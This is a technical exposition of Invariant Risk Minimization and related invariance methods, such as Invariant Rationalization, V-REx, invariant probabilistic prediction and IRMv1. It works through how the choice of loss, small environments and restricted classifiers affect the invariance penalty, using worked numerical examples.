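The representation in the second row is the hardest for the penalty to rule out, because its conditional probabilities differ little between the two environments. When digit and colour disagree, the probability of label 1 is one half in both. When both point to label 1, it is 27/28 in one and 12/13 in the other. Under cross-entropy, the objective selects this representation for every λ between about 3 and 70, and the digit only for larger λ. A moderate penalty therefore leaves a predictor whose log risk is 1.14 in the test environment, where the colour is usually wrong, compared with 0.69 for always predicting one half.

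### How the choice of loss changes the penalty

If a representation has a gap of zero under one strictly proper loss, it has a gap of zero under all of them, but the size of a nonzero gap depends on the loss. If the class probabilities differ little between environments, the gap at r is approximately ½·w(p̄)·(variance of pₑ), where w is the weight function of the loss. For colour, w(0.85) is 2 under squared error and 7.8 under cross-entropy, so the gaps are approximately 0.0025 and 0.0098.

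Multiplying a loss by a constant changes the risk and the gap equally, so it doesn't affect the λ that the digit needs. The shape of w does affect it:

| Loss | λ for the digit to beat colour | λ for the digit to beat every other grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting loss | 11 | 38 |
| Cross-entropy | 14 | 70 |
| Squared error | 24 | 250 |
| 0-1 loss | No value is enough | No value is enough |

The hardest rival differs between environments only where the class probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The boosting loss and cross-entropy put much more weight there than squared error does, so they penalise this difference more.

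Two strictly proper losses can rank the same two representations differently by how far they are from invariance. Colour alone has a larger gap than digit and colour together under cross-entropy (0.0100 against 0.0085), but a smaller one under squared error (0.0025 against 0.0029). A gap of 0.003 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which loss produced it, and a λ tuned for one loss doesn't carry over to another.

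### Invariant Rationalization

A table of class probabilities is impossible for images or text, but we can estimate the gap by training two predictors. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, do this for rationales, which are short extracts from a text that suffice to predict its label. Their system has three networks:

- a generator that selects the extract Z;
- an environment-agnostic predictor, which predicts the label from Z;
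- an environment-aware predictor, which predicts the label from Z and the environment.

Both predictors minimise cross-entropy. The generator minimises the environment-agnostic predictor's loss plus λ times an increasing function of the difference between the two losses. If the predictors are flexible enough, their losses reach H(Y | Z) and H(Y | Z, E), so the difference equals the gap. When an extract's meaning varies between environments, the environment-aware predictor can achieve a lower loss than the agnostic one, which raises the penalty. The environment-aware predictor must be trained well, because a poor one makes the gap look smaller than it is.

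Chang and colleagues use an example with a binary cause and a binary effect of the label, each of which agrees with the label 90% of the time. In a second environment, the cause equals 1 in 60% of cases instead of 50%. The probability of the label given the cause doesn't change, but the probability of label 1 when the effect is 1 rises from 0.900 to 0.926. With equal weights, the gap for the effect is only about 0.0012 nats. But the effect's advantage in pooled log risk is equally small, so a λ of about 1 is enough to select the cause. The λ needed depends on both how much better the unstable feature predicts and how much it varies.

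In their first experiment, Chang and colleagues added a comma or a full stop to film reviews. The mark agreed with the review's sentiment in 90% of cases in one training environment and 70% in the other, which gives the punctuation a gap of about 0.032 nats. At test time, the agreement was 10% and 30%. A standard method that selects the most predictive extract chose the punctuation in 78% of test reviews and was 72% accurate. Invariant Rationalization never chose it and was 87% accurate. However, Chang and colleagues tuned λ on reviews in which the punctuation carried no information about the sentiment, and practitioners usually don't have such data.

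The second experiment aimed to select the words about one aspect of a beer from reviews in which ratings for appearance, aroma and palate are correlated. With 20-word extracts about appearance, Invariant Rationalization had an F1 score of 53 out of 100 for overlap with human annotations, while two competing methods scored 12 and 14. With 10-word extracts about aroma, it did no better than the stronger competing method. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies the same three networks to toxic language detection, where misleading words are also common.

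### From the gap to a gradient penalty

In a 2019 blog post, the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár interpreted IRM to mean that φ should be informative about the label, and that the environment should add no information about it once φ is known. This interpretation also connects the gap to the gradient penalty in IRMv1.

We can improve the best shared classifier for each environment by taking one small gradient step on that environment's risk. A step of size η lowers the risk by about η times the squared length of the gradient. If the shared classifier is already optimal in an environment, the gradient there is zero. We can therefore use the average squared gradient in place of the gap, without training a second predictor.

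The shared colour classifier gives a green image a raw score of 1.73, the log-odds of 0.85. We multiply all scores by a scale factor and differentiate the log risk with respect to that factor. When the factor is 1, the derivative is −0.087 in one environment and +0.087 in the other. The IRMv1 penalty is the square of this derivative, 0.0075 in each environment. Dividing the penalty by twice the second derivative of the pooled risk gives 0.0098, close to the true gap of 0.0100. Here, changing the scale is enough to reach the best classifier in each environment, but this is not true in general.

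### Estimating the gap from small environments

With few examples per environment, an environment-aware predictor fits noise and appears to have an advantage even when φ is invariant. Suppose we split 50,000 coloured digits into 1,024 equal environments, about 49 images each, and estimate every class probability by its frequency in the training data. By a standard approximation, each additional estimated probability lowers the average log loss by about 1/(2 × 50,000). For the digit, with two values and 1,023 additional environments, the estimated gap is about 0.020 nats, although the true gap is zero. The estimated gap is about 0.030 for colour and about 0.010 for a constant representation. The constant beats the digit once λ exceeds about 13, but the digit beats colour only when λ is above 14, so no λ selects the digit.

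Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Invariance Learning*, kept the 50,000 images fixed and divided the two training environments into more and more parts. With 1,024 parts, IRMv1 had a test accuracy of 50.4%, no better than guessing, and a variant of Invariant Rationalization reached 57.3%.

Their own method, which reached 67.2%, reverses the prediction task. One network predicts the environment from φ(X) and another predicts it from φ(X) and the label, and the penalty is the difference between their losses. Each class has many examples even when each environment has few. Under cross-entropy, this difference is the original gap, because mutual information is symmetric:

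I(Y; E | φ(X)) = H(E | φ(X)) − H(E | φ(X), Y).

Lin and colleagues use squared error because their environments are points in time, and nearby times should count as similar. Squared error returns only the mean, so their penalty misses any dependence on time that leaves the average time of each class the same.

### What a gap of zero is worth

A gap of exactly zero shows invariance only across the training environments. Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, use the same pair of predictors but argue that they can miss what they call pseudo-invariant features. If several numbers describe the background of a photograph, and there are no more training environments than numbers, some combination of the numbers can take the same value in every training environment and a different value elsewhere. They therefore add a penalty on how much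 information φ retains about the input, which excludes redundant features. In their benchmarks, it improved accuracy by an average of 2.8 or 3.8 percentage points over methods such as IRM, depending on the evaluation metric.

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, consider all environments in which the label depends in the same way on certain inputs. They prove that, for both squared error and cross-entropy, the IRM solution has the lowest possible worst-case risk over these environments. The theorem assumes that every representation that is invariant in training is invariant in every environment, that the training data cover all values of those inputs, and that some technical conditions hold. Pseudo-invariant features violate the first assumption, and the training data alone can't show whether it holds.

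Reducing the gap to zero also has a cost, which Slavutsky and Blei express in an identity for cross-entropy:

I(Y; X | φ) = I(Y; E | φ) + I(Y; X | E, φ) − I(Y; E | X).

The left side is the increase in pooled log risk when φ replaces the full input. The right side is the gap for φ, plus the information lost within each environment, minus the gap for the full input. For the digit, the identity is 0.2079 = 0 + 0.2164 − 0.0085. Discarding colour removes a gap of 0.0085 nats but raises the pooled risk by 0.2079. This makes predictions worse if future environments resemble the training ones, so it is worthwhile only if the association between colour and label may reverse.

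Slavutsky and Blei study the first case, in which new environments come from the same population as the training ones and the environment may affect the label directly, as when hospitals use different diagnostic criteria. They model the effect of each environment as a random shift in the raw score and average over the possible shifts. On four molecular prediction tasks, their method was more accurate than ERM, IRM and two other invariance methods. On one task it reached 87% accuracy, against 65% for both ERM and IRM, although the competing methods' results varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. They didn't test a method that penalises the gap directly. *When Shift Happens* (2025) also favours keeping information that predicts the label within environments. It argues that this can improve predictions when hidden common causes of the inputs and labels shift, as long as the environment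 carries no sensitive information.

Lopez-Paz, a co-author of the original IRM paper, concedes that the evidence that IRM outperforms ERM was limited. He attributes this partly to the label, which gives only a few bits per example and so reveals little about which features a model used. He suggests looking for invariance in the longer outputs of language models instead, by asking the same question in several contexts, such as from the perspectives of different medical specialists, and keeping what the answers have in common. He only sketches this idea and reports no experiments.

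## If the class probabilities agree, is the loss the same in every environment?

The loss can differ between environments even when the class probabilities agree. Suppose φ sorts chest X-rays into those with a faint shadow and those with a dense one, and at every hospital the probability of pneumonia is 0.5 for a faint shadow and 0.9 for a dense one. Then φ is conditionally invariant, and the classifier that predicts 0.5 and 0.9 is optimal at every hospital. Its expected log loss is 0.693 nats for a faint shadow and 0.325 for a dense one. Its log risk is therefore 0.509 at a hospital where half of the X-rays have a dense shadow, but 0.362 at one where 90% do, because pneumonia is easier to predict from a dense shadow.

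Other losses also differ between the hospitals. The squared-error risk is 0.170 at the first and 0.106 at the second, and the error rates are 30% and 14%. The gap from the previous section is zero here because it compares a shared classifier with the best classifier for the same hospital, and the two are the same.

The risk of the optimal classifier can still be the same under every mix, but with two classes and a strictly proper loss this requires φ to have at most two different class probabilities. This is because the lowest expected loss is a strictly concave function of p, which takes each of its values at no more than two probabilities. In the coloured-digit experiment, a high digit has probability 0.75 and a low one 0.25. The expected log loss is 0.562 for both, so the risk is the same however common each is.

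### Splitting the risk in a new environment

Suppose a model learns the best classifier on φ from a source environment s, and we then run it in a target environment t. Wu and colleagues write its log risk in the target as an exact sum of four terms:

- the risk in the source;
- the regret in the target from using the source's class probabilities, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target's class probabilities to the source's;
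- the change in the entropy of the label given φ, averaged over the target's values of φ;
- the change in risk that comes only from the new mix of values of φ.

The proof uses an imaginary environment m, which has the target's mix of representations and the source's class probabilities. Write R for the risk and fₛ and fₜ for the best classifiers in the source and the target. Then

Rₜ(fₛ) − Rₛ(fₛ) = [Rₜ(fₛ) − Rₜ(fₜ)] + [Rₜ(fₜ) − Rₘ(fₛ)] + [Rₘ(fₛ) − Rₛ(fₛ)].

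The brackets are the last three terms of the list, in order. In the middle bracket, each classifier is optimal for its own environment and the mix is the same, so only the randomness of the label differs. In the last bracket, the class probabilities are the same and only the mix differs. The same argument holds for any proper loss if we replace the divergence with that loss's regret and the entropy with its lowest expected loss.

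The table applies the formula to the X-rays and to a classifier that uses only the colour of a digit.

| Change from source to target | Source risk | Regret | Change in label entropy | Change in mix | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint shadows fall from 50% to 10% of X-rays | 0.509 | 0 | 0 | −0.147 | 0.362 |
| Colour matches the label in 90% of images instead of 80% | 0.500 | 0.037 | −0.175 | 0 | 0.362 |
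| Colour matches the label in 10% of images instead of 90% | 0.325 | 1.758 | 0 | 0 | 2.083 |

The X-ray example isolates the mix term. In the second row, the risk falls because the labels have become easier to predict, even though the classifier has become wrong. (The two target risks of 0.362 agree by coincidence.) We therefore can't tell from a change in risk whether the class probabilities have changed, or even whether the classifier is still optimal.

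If φ is conditionally invariant and the source covers every value of φ that occurs in the target, the regret and the change in label entropy are zero and only the mix term remains. Wu and colleagues bound this term by the largest entropy of the label at any value of φ, multiplied by the total variation distance between the two mixes. That distance is the share of cases whose value of φ would have to change to turn one mix into the other. If the hospital with few faint shadows is the source, the bound is 0.693 × 0.4 = 0.277 and the actual increase is 0.147. The largest entropy depends only on the source, so a method can estimate it from labelled source data. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest looking for representations on which the label is about equally hard to predict at every value.

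### A changing mix of digits

Wu and colleagues altered the coloured-digit experiment to test how IRM performs when the mix of high and low digits differs between environments. In the original, both are equally common in each training environment. Wu and colleagues made low digits rarer in one and more common in the other, and left the colour rates unchanged. The table shows their results with 100,000 images per training environment.

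| Low digits in the two training environments | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 33% and 67% | 75% | 60% |
| 23% and 77% | 83% | 27% |
| 9% and 91% | 85% | 17% |

(The main text of the paper describes the control parameter as if raising it increased the shift. By the paper's own construction and full results, lowering it does.)

Wu and colleagues take the falling test accuracy as evidence that a shift in the mix harms generalisation. But the mix term is zero for the digit, so it can't be the direct cause. A classifier that used only the digit would be 75% accurate under every mix. The digit also remains conditionally invariant, because the experiment flips a random quarter of the labels whichever digits are common. Once the mixes differ, the digit is the only invariant grouping of the four kinds of image, so exact IRM with cross-entropy would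 select it in every row.

The accuracies suggest that the trained network switched to colour instead. Predicting by colour gives 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test environment, close to the accuracies in the last row. If so, the loss in the test environment comes from changed class probabilities, as in the last row of the earlier table. The experiment is therefore evidence that unequal mixes can make a practical training method fail to find the invariant representation. It doesn't measure how much a change of mix raises the loss of a model that has found it.

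### Making the risks equal

Some methods compare the risks themselves instead of the optimal classifiers. Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2021, tries to reduce the differences in risk between training environments. Its variant V-REx minimises

average of Rₑ(f) + λ · (variance of Rₑ(f) across the environments),

where f is the whole predictor, from input to output. With two environments, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the risks.

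Requiring equal training risks works well on coloured digits. Let c be the share of images whose colour matches the label. The risk of any predictor is c·A + (1 − c)·B, where A is its average loss on images whose colour matches and B is its average loss on the others. If the risk is the same at c = 0.9 and c = 0.8, then A = B, and the risk is the same at every c, including c = 0.1, the test environment. At c = 0.5 the colour contains no information about the label, so no predictor can have a log risk below 0.562. A predictor with equal training risks therefore has a risk of at least 0.562 in every environment, and the digit predictor reaches this value.

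This argument doesn't need a strictly proper loss. IRM with 0-1 loss selects the colour rule, but that rule has an error rate of 10% in one environment and 20% in the other, and V-REx penalises the difference. The digit rule has an error rate of 25% in both, so V-REx selects it once λ exceeds 40. V-REx can detect the change because it compares the minimum loss across environments, whereas the IRM constraint compares only the minimisers.

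However, neither equal risk nor conditional invariance implies the other. The X-ray classifier has different risks at the two hospitals although its class probabilities agree. Conversely, risks can be equal when class probabilities differ, because the differences can cancel in the average. Suppose two values of φ are equally common, with class probabilities 0.4 and 0.7 in one environment and 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. The best shared classifier predicts 0.35 and 0.65, and its log risk is 0.647 in both environments. The V-REx penalty is therefore zero, although the class probabilities differ between environments at both values of φ.

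Requiring equal risk is a mistake when some environments are harder than others. At the two hospitals, the difference in risk is 0.4 times the difference between the average losses for faint and dense shadows. No classifier can bring the loss for faint shadows below 0.693, so the only way to make the risks equal is to predict dense shadows worse. With λ below about 24, V-REx leaves the predictions at 0.5 for faint shadows and 0.9 for dense ones. At λ = 100 it predicts 0.56 for a dense shadow (or 0.998, which has the same expected loss). As λ grows further, this prediction approaches 0.5 or 0.999 and the risk approaches 0.693 at both hospitals, which makes predictions much worse at the second hospital and no better at the first.

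A more serious failure occurs when the amount of noise in the outcome differs between environments. In the regression example by Arjovsky and colleagues, the cause X₁ predicts Y with an expected squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The ERM predictor relies mostly on the effect X₂ and has errors of 0.92 and 0.96. Its errors have a lower mean and variance, so it achieves a lower V-REx objective than the causal predictor at every λ. IRM with squared error selects X₁.

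V-REx is therefore reasonable if we have reason to believe that the right predictor is equally accurate in every environment, as in the digit experiment. It usually isn't equally accurate across real hospitals, where one treats mostly routine cases and another takes the difficult referrals.

### Two invariant predictors

Unequal risks can also mislead IRM itself. Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which IRM finds all the right invariant predictors and then picks the worse of two. The outcome Y is 1 or −1, and the inputs X₁ and X₂ take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the expected outcome is 0.3·X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3·X₂ given X₂ alone. The two predictors

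f₁ = 0.3·X₁ and f₂ = 0.3·X₂

are both invariant, and the paper proves that almost any two training environments are enough to rule out predictors that use both inputs.

The environments differ in a number θ between −1/6 and 1/3. X₁ always takes its three values equally often, while X₂ is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ. An input of 0 tells us nothing about the outcome, so X₂ becomes less useful as θ rises. With half the squared error as the loss, the risks are

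R(f₁) = 0.47 and R(f₂) = 0.47 + 0.09·θ.

If θ is negative in all the training environments, f₂ has the lower training risk and IRM selects it. But as θ approaches 1/3, the risk of f₂ approaches 0.50, no better than always predicting 0, while the risk of f₁ stays at 0.47. The class probabilities given X₂ are the same in every environment, so the risk of f₂ again changes only because the mix of X₂ values changes.

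V-REx would select f₁ over f₂ if the penalty weight λ were large enough, because f₁ has the same risk in every environment. But with training environments at θ = −0.10 and θ = −0.05, the risks of f₂ are 0.4610 and 0.4655, which are so close that λ would have to exceed about 1,300.

Kamath and colleagues consider a stronger requirement, that the label and the representation have the same joint distribution in every environment. A classifier on φ would then have the same risk everywhere, and in this example we would choose f₁. But no representation, including the correct one, can meet this requirement if the label is more common in some environments than in others, as when a disease is rare at one hospital and common at another.

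Wu and colleagues observed a related problem in domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), which train φ so that its distribution is the same in the source and the target. They used ordinary handwritten digits as the source and digits on coloured photographic backgrounds as the target, and made some digits much rarer in the target. As they increased this skew, DANN lost more accuracy compared with a version that resampled the source to match the target's digit frequencies, which a practitioner would rarely know. Without the resampling, DANN has to distort a good representation, because the distribution of a good representation changes with the digit frequencies.

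### Forecasting a whole distribution

For numerical outcomes, whether any prediction can have the same loss in every environment depends on what we predict. *Invariant Probabilistic Prediction* (Henzi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares forecasts of a single number with forecasts of a whole distribution. In its model, environments differ through interventions on the inputs X, such as switching off a gene, while the mechanism that produces the outcome Y from X stays fixed. The model allows hidden confounding, where an unobserved variable affects both X and Y. The distribution of Y given X can then differ between environments, so the full input need not be conditionally invariant. The distribution of Y when someone sets X to a given value does stay the same, and the paper aims to predict this interventional distribution.

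A point forecast can have the same expected loss in every environment. Suppose Y = μ(X) + noise, where the noise has mean zero and interventions don't affect it. The mean squared error of the forecast μ(X) is then the variance of the noise under every intervention on X. Henzi and colleagues show that μ is the only forecast that minimises the worst-case error over all these interventions. They extend the result to other features of the distribution, such as quantiles, provided that the loss elicits the feature and depends only on the difference between outcome and forecast.

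Distribution forecasts are harder when the spread of Y depends on the inputs. Take

Y = μ(X₁) + σ(X₂)·ε,

where ε is standard normal, and suppose that interventions can set μ to any number and σ to any positive number. Henzi and colleagues prove that under no strictly proper loss does the correct forecast have the same expected loss in all environments.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the expected loss of a correct forecast were the same for every normal distribution. We can subtract this constant from the loss, so that every correct forecast has expected loss 0. By strict propriety, forecasting one normal distribution when another is true then has an expected loss above 0. We can produce the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 by drawing a mean Z from the standard normal distribution and then drawing the outcome from a normal distribution with mean Z and variance 1. For each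 value of Z, the forecast "mean 0, variance 2" is wrong, so its expected loss is above 0, and so is the average over Z. But this average is the expected loss of a correct forecast, which is 0 by assumption.

By the same reasoning, the expected loss of a correct report can't be equal at class probabilities 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, because 0.7 is the average of 0.5 and 0.9 and the lowest expected loss is strictly concave in the class probability.

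Equal loss remains possible if we restrict the interventions. Under log loss, the expected loss of the correct forecast is a constant plus the average of log σ(X), so it stays the same whenever this average does. Henzi and colleagues concentrate on the model

Y = βᵀX + exp(γᵀX)·ε,

where β and γ are lists of coefficients, one per input. Statisticians call such a model heteroscedastic, because the noise level varies with the inputs. Here log σ(X) is γᵀX, so interventions may change the variances and correlations of the inputs freely. They may also shift the mean of X, as long as γᵀX has the same mean as before. If the mean of γᵀX rises by 0.2, the expected log loss of the correct forecast rises by 0.2, because cases with noisier outcomes have become more common.

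The requirements for keeping the expected loss constant depend on which strictly proper loss is used. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution with the outcome. Its expected value is the average of the product of σ(X) and a quantity that depends on ε, so keeping it constant generally requires knowing how the hidden confounder links X to ε. A rescaled version, the SCRPS, behaves like log loss, and keeping its expected value constant requires knowing only the distribution of X. Prediction intervals are more robust than either score, because the 90% interval of the correct interventional distribution contains 90% of outcomes under every intervention on X, even one that changes the expected loss.

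### Invariant probabilistic prediction

Henzi and colleagues turn this into a method, invariant probabilistic prediction (IPP). It minimises a weighted average of the environments' risks under a strictly proper loss, plus λ times a measure of how much the risks differ. V-REx is the special case where the weights are equal and the measure is the variance of the risks. IPP aims to find the parameter values with the lowest risk among those whose risk is the same in every environment. If these values are unique and some regularity conditions hold, the estimates converge to them as the sample size grows, provided that λ also grows, but more slowly than the square root of the sample size.

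In the normal model above, the true β and γ are the unique solution under log loss if there is no hidden confounding. With confounding, they are still the unique solution if there are more environments than inputs and the confounding varies enough between environments. If the confounding were similar in every environment, we could not separate the effect of the inputs from that of the hidden variable.

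The paper also gives a rule for choosing λ that uses only training data. The rule raises λ until a statistical test no longer finds a significant difference between the average losses in the training environments. This avoids tuning λ on data that resemble the test environment.

In simulations with five inputs, six training environments and hidden confounding, the penalty reduced the bias in β, but too large a λ made the estimates worse again. When the test data came from the pooled training distribution, fitting without a penalty was best. Across several kinds of intervention on the inputs, IPP had the lower maximum loss, and with enough data its loss varied little.

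In the second experiment, the task was to predict the activity of one gene in single cells from that of nine others. The training data had 11,485 cells without interventions and nine smaller environments, each with an intervention on one of the nine input genes. More than 400 other environments had interventions on other genes, and Henzi and colleagues tested on the 50 whose distributions differed most from the training data. IPP had smaller errors than the competing methods, especially in the worst environments, and its errors varied least. With a suitable λ, its 90% prediction intervals had close to 90% coverage on average.

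A neural network version of IPP also predicted the mean better than a V-REx network with the same architecture. This is somewhat surprising, since V-REx was trained on squared error, the loss used in the comparison. Henzi and colleagues conclude that fitting the whole distribution may be worthwhile even if we only need its mean. However, the evidence comes from one dataset, whose interventions may not satisfy the assumptions of the theory.

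### The lowest worst-case risk

An invariant predictor can have different risks in different environments and still have the lowest worst-case risk. Toyota and Fukumizu split the input into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and consider the set of all environments with the same class probabilities given X₁. X₁ can have any distribution, and X₂ can have any relationship with the label. They show that the predictor that reports the class probabilities given X₁ has the lowest worst-case risk over this set.

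In the proof, f is any competitor and a is any environment. Let b be an environment where X₁ and the label have the same joint distribution as in a, but X₂ is drawn independently of both. The class probabilities given X₁ are the same in b as in a, so b belongs to the set. X₂ doesn't help predict the label in b, so f can't have a lower risk there than the invariant predictor. The invariant predictor ignores X₂, so its risk is the same in b as in a. The worst-case risk of f is therefore at least the invariant predictor's risk in a. This holds for every a, so the worst-case risk of f is at least the invariant predictor's worst-case risk.

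Toyota and Fukumizu prove this for squared error and cross-entropy, but the argument works for any proper loss. The class probabilities must minimise the expected loss, but other predictions may minimise it too.

To conclude that IRM finds such a predictor, they also need every invariant representation to depend on X₁ alone. Suppose φ also responds to X₂, so that two X-rays with the same X₁ get different values of φ if they come from different types of scanner. The set contains an environment in which, among patients with this X₁, all those with pneumonia had scanner A and all the others had scanner B, and another environment in which the scanners are swapped. Given φ, the probability of pneumonia for a scanner-A image is then 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so φ is not invariant. This construction requires both labels to be possible at every value of X₁, which their theorem for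 cross-entropy assumes. The theorem also requires φ to have more dimensions than X₁, so that it can preserve all of X₁, and lets φ and the classifier be any continuous functions.

The most demanding assumption, from the previous section, is that invariance in training carries over to every environment in the set. Toyota and Fukumizu note that nobody has found conditions on the training environments that guarantee this for such a large set. The assumption fails in the example of Kamath and colleagues, where X₂ has a stable relationship with the outcome in every environment they consider. A larger set, in which only the relationship with X₁ is fixed, contains environments where f₂ is useless or worse, but no training environment from the original family would reveal this.

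Lowest worst-case risk is also a weak criterion when the set of environments includes every mix. In the X-ray example, the worst environment contains only faint shadows, where a classifier that reports 0.5 has a risk of 0.693. Reporting any value between 0.5 and 0.999 for dense shadows leaves the worst-case risk at 0.693, so a classifier that reports 0.5 for every patient meets this criterion as well as one that reports the true probabilities. IRM with cross-entropy reports 0.9 for dense shadows because it also minimises the training risk.

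## What remains of the guarantee when the classifier is restricted, as in IRMv1?

In the proof that a shared optimal classifier implies equal class probabilities, we change the classifier's output at one value of the representation and leave all other outputs alone. IRMv1, the version of IRM that researchers usually train, only permits multiplying every output by the same number. With such a limited classifier, two environments can share an optimal classifier although their class probabilities differ, even under squared error or cross-entropy. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a paper on text classification, describes IRMv1 as the typical practical form of IRM, and *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) uses its penalty as a baseline in a search for directions in a language model's activations that represent concepts.

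### From IRM to IRMv1

The IRM constraint requires a new optimisation in every training environment each time φ changes, which takes too much computation for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty in several steps.

Invariant Risk Minimization first restricts the classifier to linear functions of φ. Under squared error, the best weights in each environment have a formula, so an obvious penalty is their squared distance from the shared weights. This penalty behaves badly in the paper's regression example, where X₁ is a cause of the outcome and X₂ is an effect. Suppose φ outputs X₁ and c·X₂, and the shared classifier ignores the second output. At c = 0 the representation is invariant. For a tiny c, however, the best classifier in each environment multiplies c·X₂ by a huge weight to undo the scaling, so the penalty is huge too. The penalty falls as c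 grows and φ relies more on X₂, so gradient descent would move away from the invariant solution.

The squared length of the gradient of each environment's risk, taken with respect to the shared weights, avoids this problem. It varies smoothly with φ and is zero exactly when the shared weights are optimal among linear classifiers. One loophole remains. If we halve the outputs of φ and double the weights, the predictions stay the same but the penalty falls. Arjovsky and colleagues closed the loophole by fixing the classifier in advance, and showed that for linear representations the single number 1 is enough. The representation then outputs the prediction itself, which we can call f. IRMv1 chooses f to

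minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (derivative of Rₑ(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The factor w stays fixed during training and matters only through the derivative. Squaring a noisy estimate of that derivative gives a value that is too large on average, so implementations estimate it on two separate batches and multiply the results. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* uses the even-numbered examples for one estimate and the odd-numbered examples for the other.

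### One equation per environment

Code the labels as −1 and +1, so that under squared error f predicts the mean label and (1 + f)/2 is the reported probability of label +1. For half the squared error, the derivative at w = 1 is the mean of f(f − Y). The penalty is therefore zero exactly when

Eₑ[ f(X)·(f(X) − Y) ] = 0 in every training environment e.

For logistic loss, f is a raw score and tanh(f/2) is the mean label it predicts. The condition becomes

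Eₑ[ f(X)·(tanh(f(X)/2) − Y) ] = 0.

Both risks are convex in w, so a zero derivative means that no rescaling of f lowers the risk. To compare the condition for squared error with calibration, we can group the cases by the output r that they receive:

Σᵣ Pₑ(f = r) · r · (r − Eₑ[Y | f = r]) = 0.

If f is calibrated in environment e, every bracket is zero, so the sum is zero. Calibration in every environment therefore implies a zero penalty. The converse fails because the terms can cancel when outputs are too high in some cases and too low in others. Cases with an output of 0 also don't affect the condition, because their weight r is 0. A predictor that always outputs 0 therefore satisfies it, even in an environment where 90% of the labels are +1. Arjovsky and colleagues noticed this and expected the risk term in the objective to rule such a predictor out. They left open whether some other non-invariant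 predictor could have both a low risk and a zero penalty.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) gives a formulation that covers every choice of classifier family. Suppose the classifier can add a small multiple of g(f) to the output, for any g in some family. If f is already optimal, then Eₑ[g(f)·(f − Y)] = 0 for every such g. With an unrestricted family, g can be non-zero at a single output, as in the earlier proof, so f must be calibrated at that output in every environment. With only g(f) = f, we learn that Eₑ[fY] = Eₑ[f²]. Both sides can vary between environments, so this equation doesn't establish that anything is invariant.

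Kamath and colleagues prove that linear classifiers allow the same predictors as a single scale factor, no matter how many outputs φ has. They also prove that every predictor that satisfies the full IRM constraint satisfies the scalar one, so restricting the classifier can add solutions but not remove any.

### A predictor that passes with the wrong probabilities

Kamath and colleagues answered the open question with a simplified version of the coloured digits. The inputs are two bits, the digit (high or low) and the colour, each coded −1 or +1. The digit differs from the label in 10% of cases in every environment. The colour differs from the label in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other.

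Consider the predictor that outputs 0.9557 when the digit and colour are both +1, and 0.2943 when the digit is +1 and the colour is −1. Flipping the signs of both features flips the sign of the output, so by symmetry it is enough to check the cases where the digit is +1.

| Colour wrong in | Features | Share of cases | Output | True mean label | Contribution to the mean of f(f − Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
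| 20% | Agree | 0.74 | 0.9557 | 0.946 | +0.0069 |
| 20% | Disagree | 0.26 | 0.2943 | 0.385 | −0.0069 |
| 25% | Agree | 0.70 | 0.9557 | 0.929 | +0.0182 |
| 25% | Disagree | 0.30 | 0.2943 | 0.500 | −0.0182 |

The contributions cancel in both environments, so the penalty is exactly zero. But the output is wrong in all four rows, and the true mean labels differ between the environments. When the features disagree, the label that the digit indicates has probability 0.69 in one environment and 0.75 in the other, while the predictor outputs 0.65 in both.

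The next table gives half the squared error in the training environments and in a test environment where the colour is wrong 90% of the time.

| Predictor | Output if features agree | Output if they disagree | Colour wrong in 20% | Colour wrong in 25% | Colour wrong in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.9375 | 0.4464 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a scalar classifier | 0.9557 | 0.2943 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
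| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(Kamath and colleagues list 0.28 for ERM in the last column, but the outputs they give for it lead to 0.30.)

The scalar version of IRM selects the third predictor because it has the lowest training risk of those that satisfy its constraint. This predictor relies on colour more than the ERM predictor does and performs worse in the test environment. Raising λ in IRMv1 moves the solution smoothly from the ERM predictor to this one, so both problems get worse.

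### Where the extra solution comes from

Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, found a short derivation of the solution, which Kamath and colleagues include. Write f = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, where X₁ is the digit and X₂ the colour. Let a be the correlation of the digit with the label, here 0.8, and bₑ that of the colour, here 0.6 and 0.5. The zero-penalty condition is

w₁² + w₂² + 2·w₁w₂·a·bₑ = w₁a + w₂bₑ.

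Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 2·w₁w₂·a = w₂, so either w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625. If w₂ = 0, the solution is the digit predictor with w₁ = 0.8 or the constant 0. If w₁ = 0.625, then w₂² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²), so w₂ = ±0.331. The sum and difference of 0.625 and 0.331 are the two outputs above, 0.9557 and 0.2943.

For these weights the terms with bₑ cancel, so the condition holds at every colour flip rate. Additional training environments therefore can't exclude the solution, and the scalar version still selects it as long as the colour is wrong in fewer than about 29% of cases on average. The solution exists only if a² is greater than 1/2, so the digit must be wrong in fewer than 14.6% of cases (or more than 85.4%). In the original Colored MNIST experiment the digit is wrong in 25% of cases, so the scalar version happens to select the digit there, as full IRM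 does.

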